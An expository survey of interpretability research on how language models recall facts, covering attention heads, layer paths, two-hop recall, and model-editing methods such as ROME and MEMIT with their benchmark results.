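Across 106 prompts and ten relations, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The importance of subject heads varied widely between relations. Removing their direct contribution raised the prediction error by 17% for athletes' sports but by 250% for the countries of landmarks. The boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a head counted as a subject head if it drew more than ten times as much of the answer's score from the subject as from the relation.

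This differs in part from the account of Geva and colleagues, where the relation determines what the final token extracts from the subject. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases where the relation changed how strongly a head attended to the subject, all involving countries. How much the relation affects extraction may depend on the model. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head that attended to the relation's tokens favored the right sport for each athlete. It stopped doing so when Chughtai and colleagues prevented those tokens from attending to the athlete's name, so an earlier head had evidently copied information about the athlete to those tokens.

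### Trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

None of this explains how the early layers find a subject's attributes. In 2023, a team of researchers tried to work that out at the level of individual neurons in Pythia-2.8B, using the narrow task of recalling which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. In their simplified circuit, attention in the first two layers combines the parts of an athlete's name at its last token, and five MLP layers then produce a hidden state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The team could remove almost everything else between the name and this state with little loss of accuracy.

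They could not explain what happens inside the five MLP layers. One hypothesis was that the first of these layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, and the later ones look that code up. If so, a classifier should do no better than chance on the states in between, but its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer. The lookup was also not confined to particular neurons or a single layer. The layers depended on one another, so they were not repeating the same computation.

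The team came to think there may be little to explain. No rule connects the name Tim Duncan with basketball or George Brett with baseball, so a network has to memorize each pair. Training can produce many arrangements of weights that give the right pairs, and nothing in training favors one that people can interpret. The experiment doesn't prove this, since five layers with about 10,000 neurons each can store 1,500 facts in many ways, and another method might find some order. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructed MLPs to store chosen facts instead of analyzing trained ones.

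### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked the coarser question of which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can give the answer. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), all with one-token answers that the model got right.

They first used an operation called "lock", which copies the hidden states at the subject's tokens after some layer into all higher layers. Those layers can still use the subject's representation but can't process it further. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", locking at a very early layer makes the model answer with a word like "The". The subject needs no more processing after the earliest layer where locking preserves the answer "German", which was layer 9 in this example.

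The "isolate" operation then tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. Only the layers in a possible path process Merkel's name, each receiving the output of the one before it in the path. The layers in between receive states from the prompt about Bill Gates, to which the model answers "English". If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the other layers to process Merkel's name.

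To find a path, they started from the name's starting vectors and skipped as many layers as possible at each step. Skipping directly to layer 5 produced "English", so the jump was too long. Skipping to layer 4 worked, and the next jump reached layer 8. They repeated this until the subject needed no more processing. The average results were as follows, with the starting vectors counted as one step:

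| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the attribute is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the minimal path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The attribute is ready early, which agrees with the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues describe. Reaching that point usually takes several layers. Qwen's paths often skip layers, but about two thirds of Llama's use every layer up to the end.

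To find the second path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to end by the layer where the attribute is normally ready. They could also combine the beginning of one path with the end of the other for about a third of the prompts (35.4% in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen), so different layers can evidently do similar work. There may be more paths, because the search considered only one jump at a time and looked for only two paths per fact.

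The finished hidden state alone is often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave it to the layers above the path but used the states for Gates everywhere below, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Conflicting information about Gates cannot fully explain these failures, because Llama still failed on 37.0% and Qwen on 62.7% when every layer received Merkel's finished state. Later tokens seem to receive information about the subject at several stages, not only when the attribute is ready. In half of Llama's paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens.

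Hochman and colleagues conclude that the usual view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is misleading, and that several layers together store each fact. Their experiment is better evidence that several layers help compute the answer than that several layers store the fact. A layer may be necessary because it joins "Angela" to "Merkel" or converts the attribute into a usable form, even if another layer stores the fact.

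They also caution that models may not use the backup paths in normal runs. The deeper layers may have kept an ability from training that has no effect unless researchers interfere. The depth of the backup paths also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest state for Merkel instead of the states for Gates, the backup paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three in Qwen, but the main paths stayed almost the same length.

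### Facts that depend on a date

The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how a year at the beginning of a sentence determines the answer, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They used four models with 7–8 billion weights and only facts for which the model gave different correct answers for different years.

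Blocking attention to the year showed that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, attention carries it to the subject's tokens. From the middle layers onward, attention also carries it directly to the final token.

Niwa and colleagues tested the route through the subject by copying the hidden state at the last subject token from a 2010 prompt into the matching 2020 prompt. This raised the score of the 2010 answer, lowered the score of the 2020 answer, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. To check whether the year has the same effect on every subject, they also estimated a general shift from other subjects, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. In these prompts, then, the subject's state already favors the fact that was true in the given year.

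The relation affected which attention heads read this state. Niwa and colleagues found the heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, and removed what those heads carried from the last subject token to the final token. The model then lost the correct answer in 52–67% of cases, compared with 8–12% for random heads with similar contributions. This result fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the relation directs the extraction, better than the results from Pythia-2.8B do.

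On the direct route, attention carries the year to the final token, where the MLPs use it to make one answer more likely. Niwa and colleagues added the attention signal for 2010 to a 2020 prompt, which closed 37–49% of the gap between the two answers. When they held the MLP outputs fixed, the same signal had almost no effect.

They then let the model use both routes, only one, or neither. In three models, the sum of the gains from each route alone was within 5% of the gain from both together, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. For 73–82% of the prompts where at least one route helped, each route helped by itself. The route through the subject accounted for 64–75% of the combined effect for political and other positions, but only 20–46% for sports teams.

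Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that put the year before the subject. In a left-to-right model, information from a later token cannot reach an earlier one, so in "Cristiano Ronaldo's team in 2010 was", information about the year could not pass through the subject's tokens on its way to the answer.

### Two-hop questions

Some questions require two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon, who does not appear in the question, is called the bridge entity. Models often fail on such questions even when they know both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the compositionality gap. Writing out the intermediate step would help, but researchers who study recall make the model answer immediately.

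Success rates vary with the model and the questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Newer models have replaced both, but a newer model isn't always better at this. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

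*ImplicitHop* (2026) compares how well models combine facts from memory with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. With their reasoning mode off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they knew each individual fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. These models can evidently combine facts, but have trouble when they must also retrieve them from their weights.

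Even combining facts in the prompt takes a lot of training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked about one of the birth years. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% they would get by guessing.

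A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. It may have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together often enough to connect them without going through Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner et al.) therefore leaves out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training texts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) removes questions that a model could answer even when part of the question was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

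Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts needed. To read a hidden state, they inserted it into another prompt containing a list of names with short descriptions, then had the model generate a description of the inserted entity. At the last token of "Imagine", this revealed the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, usually in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. The method can miss information, so the bridge entity may be present even when the method doesn't find it. Using the same method, Hochman and colleagues recovered a subject's full name on only about a tenth of their main paths.

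This order suggests why two-hop recall fails. Once the model has found Lennon, it must look up his wife in the remaining layers, but the weights that store this fact may be in layers it has already passed. If the first answer arrives too late, the model cannot go back. One would then expect the bridge entity to appear later in the failed questions:

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, correct answers |
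|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

Each number is the average layer at which an entity first became readable. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures for four of the six models, but the delay was more than two layers only in LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B.

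Biran and colleagues used a more direct test, called back-patching, which lets the model attempt the lookup again. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and continued the run from there. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is good evidence that the information was present but the remaining layers could not use it. However, the 66% is generous because it counts a success with any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and one cannot know in advance which will work.

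*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models go through the steps in order. It applies the same reading method to questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and a Llama 3 model answered correctly. At the last token of three-hop questions, the final answer became readable around layer 5 in both models, well before either of the bridge entities (layers 10–11 in GPT-J and 15–18 in Llama 3). Biran and colleagues' measurements show a milder version of this in three of their six models, where the answer appeared at the last token before the bridge entity did. The two results are compatible if the model finds the bridge entity at an earlier token and passes on only what the next step requires, but they make it hard to treat each hop as a separate block of layers.

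Experiments with invented facts prevent a model from answering through a familiar association between the beginning and end of a question. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in further training, but they could succeed when one of the facts was real. Perhaps the original training, which repeats real facts in many contexts, stores them in more layers, so the model can still retrieve one when it is needed. The experiment did not examine the models' internals to check this explanation.

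## Rewriting one fact in a layer's weights

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about where models store facts by trying to overwrite one. If a middle MLP layer looks up the Space Needle's properties at the last token of its name, then changing the layer's output there should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris however the question is worded, without changing where it places other buildings. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses a formula to calculate the change to a single weight matrix, so the model needs no further training. One edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

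### The second MLP matrix as a memory

An MLP layer computes m = W₂ σ(W₁x). ROME changes only W₂, written W from here on. It treats the activations k = σ(W₁x) as a key and the output v = Wk as the value that this key retrieves. The key is the pattern of activation across all the layer's units, a vector of 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, whereas the neuron-by-neuron reading gave each unit its own key.

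Suppose that training has stored many such pairs. Let the keys be the columns of a matrix K and the values the columns of V. A perfect memory would satisfy WK = V. If no matrix fits every pair, the best compromise keeps WK close to V by minimizing the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

A new fact is a pair (k*, v*). The edited matrix Ŵ should return exactly v* for k* and otherwise keep the error as small as possible:

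minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a vector of multipliers Λ for the constraint and look for the point where the derivative of

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

with respect to Ŵ is zero. This gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first condition removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and because C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

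Λ follows from the requirement that Ŵk* = v*. Substituting the formula for Ŵ gives Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*, so

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name.

The formula does not contain V, so an editor does not need a list of the stored values. It does contain C, which is computed from the stored keys, and nobody has a list of those. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model computed while processing Wikipedia articles, at ordinary words as well as names. Multiplying C by a constant leaves the update unchanged, so only its proportions matter. The derivation also assumes that W is already the best least-squares memory for its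 keys. Training does not guarantee this, because it minimizes errors in predicting words.

### An example in two dimensions

A small memory shows what C does. Let it hold two keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let an edit change the value of the first by δ = v* − Wk*. The value of any other key kⱼ then changes by pδ, where

p = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀkⱼ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The simplest edit would leave out C and add δk*ᵀ to W. The two keys overlap by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the second value would also shift by 60% of the change meant for the first. With C, the direction of the update is C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75). Its overlap with the first key is 1, so the first value changes by the full amount. Its overlap with the second key is 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the second value does not change.

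Now add a third stored key, (0, 1). C⁻¹k* becomes (0.82, −0.24), and the leaks are no longer zero:

| Stored keys | Update | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0.6, 0.8) | Change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Without C | 100% | 60% | not stored |
| Two | With C | 100% | 0% | not stored |
| Three | With C | 100% | 37% | −29% |

Any update formula would have this side effect when there are more keys than dimensions. Here, the second key equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third, so a linear memory that changes the first value must change at least one of the others. It could leave the third alone and change the second by 60% of the change to the first, or leave the second alone and change the third by −75% of it. ROME's update minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the second and third values.

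Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same coefficient p and measured it in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and several Llama models. They found interference in every layer of every model. Most values of p were very close to zero, a few were much larger, and bigger models had less overlap between keys. One edit should therefore disturb most other facts very little, but a long series of edits can disturb them a lot.

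### Choosing the key and the value

To find the key for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues ran the model on texts that end with the name and recorded the activations at its last token. These activations vary with the words before the name. They therefore put different random prefixes x₁ to x_N in front of the subject s, all generated by the model itself, and took the average:

k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

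The ROME paper gives the number of prefixes as 50 in one place and 20 in another. The discrepancy seems to matter little, since adding more or longer prefixes barely changed the results, and using none lowered ROME's overall score on the paper's main test only from 89.2 to 86.1.

They found the value by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The procedure replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z and adjusts z to minimize

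L(z) = −(1/N) Σ log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

where P_z stands for the model's probabilities with z in place. The first term becomes smaller as the new object o*, here "Paris", becomes more probable after the prompt p. The second is a penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to compare predictions with and without z for the prompt p′ = "The Space Needle is a". Otherwise z might produce "Paris" by turning the Space Needle into something other than a tower.

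Meng and colleagues call this side effect essence drift. When they used a form of fine-tuning to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island as a university campus. ROME's penalty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

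The penalty also covers only one prompt. The key at "le" cannot depend on the words that follow, so the new value replaces everything the layer contributes about the Space Needle. Further tests are needed to check whether the model still recalls the other facts about it.

### CounterFact and its three scores

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a set of questions used in earlier editing studies. zsRE could not show whether an edit also changed facts it should have left alone. Accuracy on unrelated questions was between 23% and 25% after every method, about the same as before editing, because a random question rarely concerns anything similar to the edited subject.

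Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false fact to write into the model, and the unedited model usually gives it a lower probability than the true one. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighborhood prompts about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. They chose neighbors that share the original answer because they expected the neighbors' vectors to lie close to the subject's, where an edit is most likely to change other facts by mistake.

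CounterFact has three main scores:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts, some of which begin with an unrelated sentence.
- The neighborhood score is the share of neighborhood prompts for which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

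The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 records:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
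| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of one layer's MLP weights on the new statement. The constrained version limits how much any weight can change. MEND trains a second network to convert the training signal for a new fact into a weight change. Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new fact, so efficacy alone hardly distinguishes them. After plain fine-tuning, the model also gave the new answer for many neighbors, and after constrained fine-tuning, it often failed on paraphrases. ROME's neighborhood score was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's.

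The three scores show which of two answers is more probable, but not by how much. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the true object's by an average of 98 percentage points for the edited prompt, but only 63 for paraphrases. The comparison with fine-tuning is also slightly uneven, because ROME optimized its value over many random contexts with a penalty against changing the subject, while plain fine-tuning used only the bare prompt.

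This table shows 2022 results for single edits to a small model. Later methods have made tens of thousands of edits to one model, and in some cases millions. Fine-tuning has also turned out to be much stronger than the table suggests.

### Editing at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues tested whether edits work best where causal tracing finds the largest effect by applying ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Causal tracing had found the largest MLP effect around layer 17. At other tokens, edits failed on paraphrases, changed the model's answers about neighboring subjects, or both. Meng and colleagues took this agreement between editing and tracing as confirmation of where and how the model stores facts.

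Much of this pattern would likely appear even if the old fact were stored somewhere else. At "Space", the key is the same for the Space Needle and the Space Station, so an edit there would affect both. At "of", the key depends on how the sentence expresses the relation, so an edit may not carry over to another wording. In the lowest layers, attention may not yet have combined the parts of the name, and in the highest layers, the final token has already received information about the subject. A middle layer at the last subject token is therefore a convenient place to insert a fact, wherever the old one was stored. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, similarly observe that localization methods tend to find areas related to the entity rather than the whole fact. The sweep also compares averages, and Hase and colleagues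 later asked whether the two measurements agree for individual facts.

Meng and colleagues also edited the attention weights at layer 33, near where tracing had found a large effect at the end of the prompt. After an edit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, this model completed the original sentence with "Rome", but its answer to "What is the Eiffel Tower?" described the tower as a symbol of France. The answer from a model edited with ROME described it as the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that MLP layers recall facts and late attention only reads them out. However, the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, so the two edits differed in method as well as location.

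The best layer to edit is not always in the middle. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) selected layer 1 as the best place to edit Llama-3. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, one at a time, on 1,000 facts. The model learned the facts almost perfectly at nearly every location. In this model and two others, generalization to paraphrases was best in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again somewhat in later ones. These results show that layers outside the middle can also accept a new fact, but they do not refute the original sweep, because fine-tuning and ROME alter the weights differently.

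### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied it repeatedly to GPT-J and found that it worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. The paper introduces MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and divides the change among several layers.

For a single layer, MEMIT collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the desired values in M₁. It then minimizes the squared error over old and new memories together, which gives the update

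Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = M₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the desired and current values. C₀ plays the role of C for the old memories, multiplied by a constant λ that determines how strongly to protect them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, except that ROME insists on the exact new value and MEMIT accepts an approximation.

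Because of this compromise, MEMIT's formula makes only 45% of the desired change in the three-key example when the old memories have their original weight and the edit again targets (1, 0). The leaks shrink in proportion, to 16% and −13%. A larger λ would protect the old values better but weaken the edit further. In GPT-J, raising λ likewise improved the neighborhood score and lowered efficacy.

MEMIT makes up for part of the shortfall by using several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where the severing test had given the MLPs the largest role. The procedure has four steps:

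1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find a hidden state z at the last subject token in layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Calculate the gap between z and the current hidden state.
3. Update layer 3 so that it contributes one sixth of the gap for every fact.
4. Run the edited model again and measure the remaining gap. Update layer 4 to contribute one fifth of it, and continue in this way until layer 8 has to supply all that is left.

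The model must run again after each update because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it. Spreading the change across layers also keeps each matrix closer to its original weights.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
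| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's three scores are all close to 50, which is what a model would get by choosing between the two objects at random. The fine-tuned model still did well when the test compared probabilities, but it wrote extremely repetitive text. MEMIT avoided both problems, though it lost almost ten points on the neighborhood score. With few edits, ROME generalized slightly better to paraphrases, probably because it enforces the new value exactly.

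MEMIT worked better when it edited more of the layers in the range that tracing had suggested, and considerably worse when it edited late MLP layers or attention layers. It can also add true information. After the US elections of November 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to insert the winners into GPT-J, with an efficacy of 100% and a paraphrase score of 94%. When they inserted 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to, the model's accuracy on these facts rose from 53% to 86%.

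*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* applied MEMIT to layer 1 of Llama-3 in batches of 16 to 4,096 facts. Most scores fell as the batches grew, and the neighborhood score fell most.

Researchers now also use MEMIT to study models. Friedman and Song, for example, use it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in Gemma-2-2B and record which of the model's features change their role, to find the features related to that fact. They chose MEMIT over ROME because several studies had reported that models spread facts over multiple layers.

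### Long series of edits

In practice, corrections arrive over time, so a model may need many separate updates. MEMIT inserted its 10,000 facts all at once, which is easier. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) inserted facts into GPT-J one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the neighborhood score declined steadily and the model lost earlier edits, although MEMIT lost only a little over a third as many as ROME. With ROME, a single edit could also suddenly disable the whole model.

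These sudden failures came largely from how Meng and colleagues had programmed the method. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the code used the averaged key k* in some parts of the formula and the key without a prefix in others. In the correct formula, the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive. When the two keys are mixed, it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. When the code used the same kind of key throughout, the updates that had disabled the model became orders of magnitude smaller. Hu and colleagues call interference between keys the fundamental reason long series of edits fail, but for ROME this coding error was evidently another reason.

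*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found a further weakness in the corrected method. With averaged keys throughout, editing the facts that had caused the failures no longer damaged the model, but often did not change its answer either, because the key it computed for the bare prompt was too different from the average. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% in GPT-2 XL, which shows that the new fact was in the weights. However, a user who asks the question without a prefix would still not get the new answer.

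Newer methods last much longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, made 20,000 edits from zsRE in groups of 100 and measured how often each model gave the new answers at the end:

| Method | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.5 | 36.8 | 27.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 86.1 | 50.2 |
| UltraEdit | 85.3 | 90.1 | 78.0 |
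| StableEdit | 87.4 | 90.6 | 82.1 |

AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT-style updates to directions that the stored keys hardly use. UltraEdit, and the StableEdit method that Ma and colleagues developed from it, calculate updates from each new fact's gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should change. They first subtract the average gradient of all edits so far and rescale the result. This removes what the edits have in common, so successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions and interfere less. When Ma and colleagues removed this step from StableEdit, Mistral-7B scored almost the same as before editing, so the edits had become too weak to have an effect. In other experiments, they made 500,000 edits on one dataset and two million on another. After 500,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 71% of cases, and in 65% when they reworded the question.

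Yang and colleagues obtained strong results with ordinary fine-tuning. They noticed that researchers in editing studies usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training, raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama-3-8B. With larger training batches and a well-chosen layer, they inserted 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B. The model then gave the new answer to 99.8% of the questions, and to 57.6% when they reworded them. Its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. But an editor has to keep the earlier facts and train on them again when new ones arrive.

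The two sets of results are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found a 35% success rate for UltraEdit after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, while Ma and colleagues report 90% after 20,000. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues made the model write the whole answer by itself. The conventional test is easier because it supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer before checking each next one.

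Interference remains a problem for many of these methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) again found that MEMIT scored close to zero after a long series of edits, while AlphaEdit averaged between 0.43 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect. *ROSE* (November 2026) describes a gradual loss of both old and new facts as a common weakness of existing editing methods.

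## Checking what an edit has changed

Suppose an editor uses ROME to move Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, and the model now completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It may have learned a new fact, or only a new ending for one phrase. If it has learned a fact, several things should follow:

- It gives the same answer to a paraphrase, such as "Canada's capital is".
- It gives the same answer when a synonym replaces part of the statement.
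- It completes the inverse statement, "Rome is the capital of", with "Canada".
- It draws consequences, for example that the Tiber flows through Canada's capital.
- It answers everything else as before, including questions about Canada's languages and the capital of France.

The three CounterFact scores cover the first item and part of the last. Other researchers have written tests for the rest.

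### Paraphrases and synonyms

CounterFact only compares two probabilities, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, required the model to give the new answer. After ROME edits from CounterFact, GPT-J gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited prompts and 86.6% of the paraphrases. On zsRE, the figures were 99.2% and 94.9%.

Most of these paraphrases reword the relation and keep the subject's name. When Yao and colleagues replaced the name with an alias or synonym, ROME's score fell to 37.4% and MEMIT's to 27.7%. One likely reason is that another name for the same subject produces a different key, which ROME's edit does not cover.

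Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) got a much better result for aliases in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, at least 86.8% with every model and method. They used only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit, so the model must already have treated, say, Prince and Prince Roger Nelson as the same person. This selection may explain much of the difference.

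Niu and colleagues extended the test to other parts of a fact. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they wrote "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" instead, the edited model still recommended a dentist. In a larger test, they changed people's fields of work and then asked for their occupations. If an edit changes Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, for instance, the model should also call him a linguist. It did so about half the time.

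### The inverse statement

For the inverse test, Niu and colleagues edited the relations "capital" and "capital of", which pair each country with one city:

| Model | Relation edited | Edited prompt (%) | Further test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8 | Synonym | 52.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4 | Inverse | 23.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8 | Inverse | 25.2 |
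| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100 | Synonym | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100 | Inverse | 33.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100 | Inverse | 33.6 |

After the edit about Canada, GPT-2 XL still generated text stating that Ottawa is the capital of "Canada's federalist system of government" and that Rome is the capital of Italy. Jacques Thibodeau had already pointed out in a 2022 post, *But is it really in Rome?*, that ROME's edits work in only one direction. But Yao and colleagues found that GPT-J scored 46.4% on inverse questions after editing with ROME and 47.7% with MEMIT, compared with 8.1% with fine-tuning and zero with MEND.

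ROME's failure here is expected, because the edit takes effect when the model processes "Canada", and that word has not yet appeared in "Rome is the capital of". Models often fail in the same way on facts learned in ordinary training (the reversal curse), so a low score alone does not distinguish an edited fact from a learned one.

### Consequences

Yao and colleagues use "portability" to mean how well an edit carries over to related questions, including those about synonyms and inverses. They test an edit's consequences with questions that require one more step of reasoning. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should no longer say that he studied in Dublin. GPT-J answered 50.9% of these questions correctly after ROME edits and 52.7% after MEMIT edits, compared with roughly 90% for paraphrases. After fine-tuning, it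 answered 1.3% of the reasoning questions correctly.

Cohen and colleagues call the consequences of an edit its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on Wikidata for 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. It tests logical consequences, such as that a person with a new mother also has new siblings, and two kinds of two-step question. One kind continues from the new object ("the river that flows through the capital of Canada"). The other reaches the edited subject through a different fact ("the capital of the country where Margaret Atwood was born"). Average scores for GPT-2 XL were low:

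| Test | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, continuing from the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, reaching the edited subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
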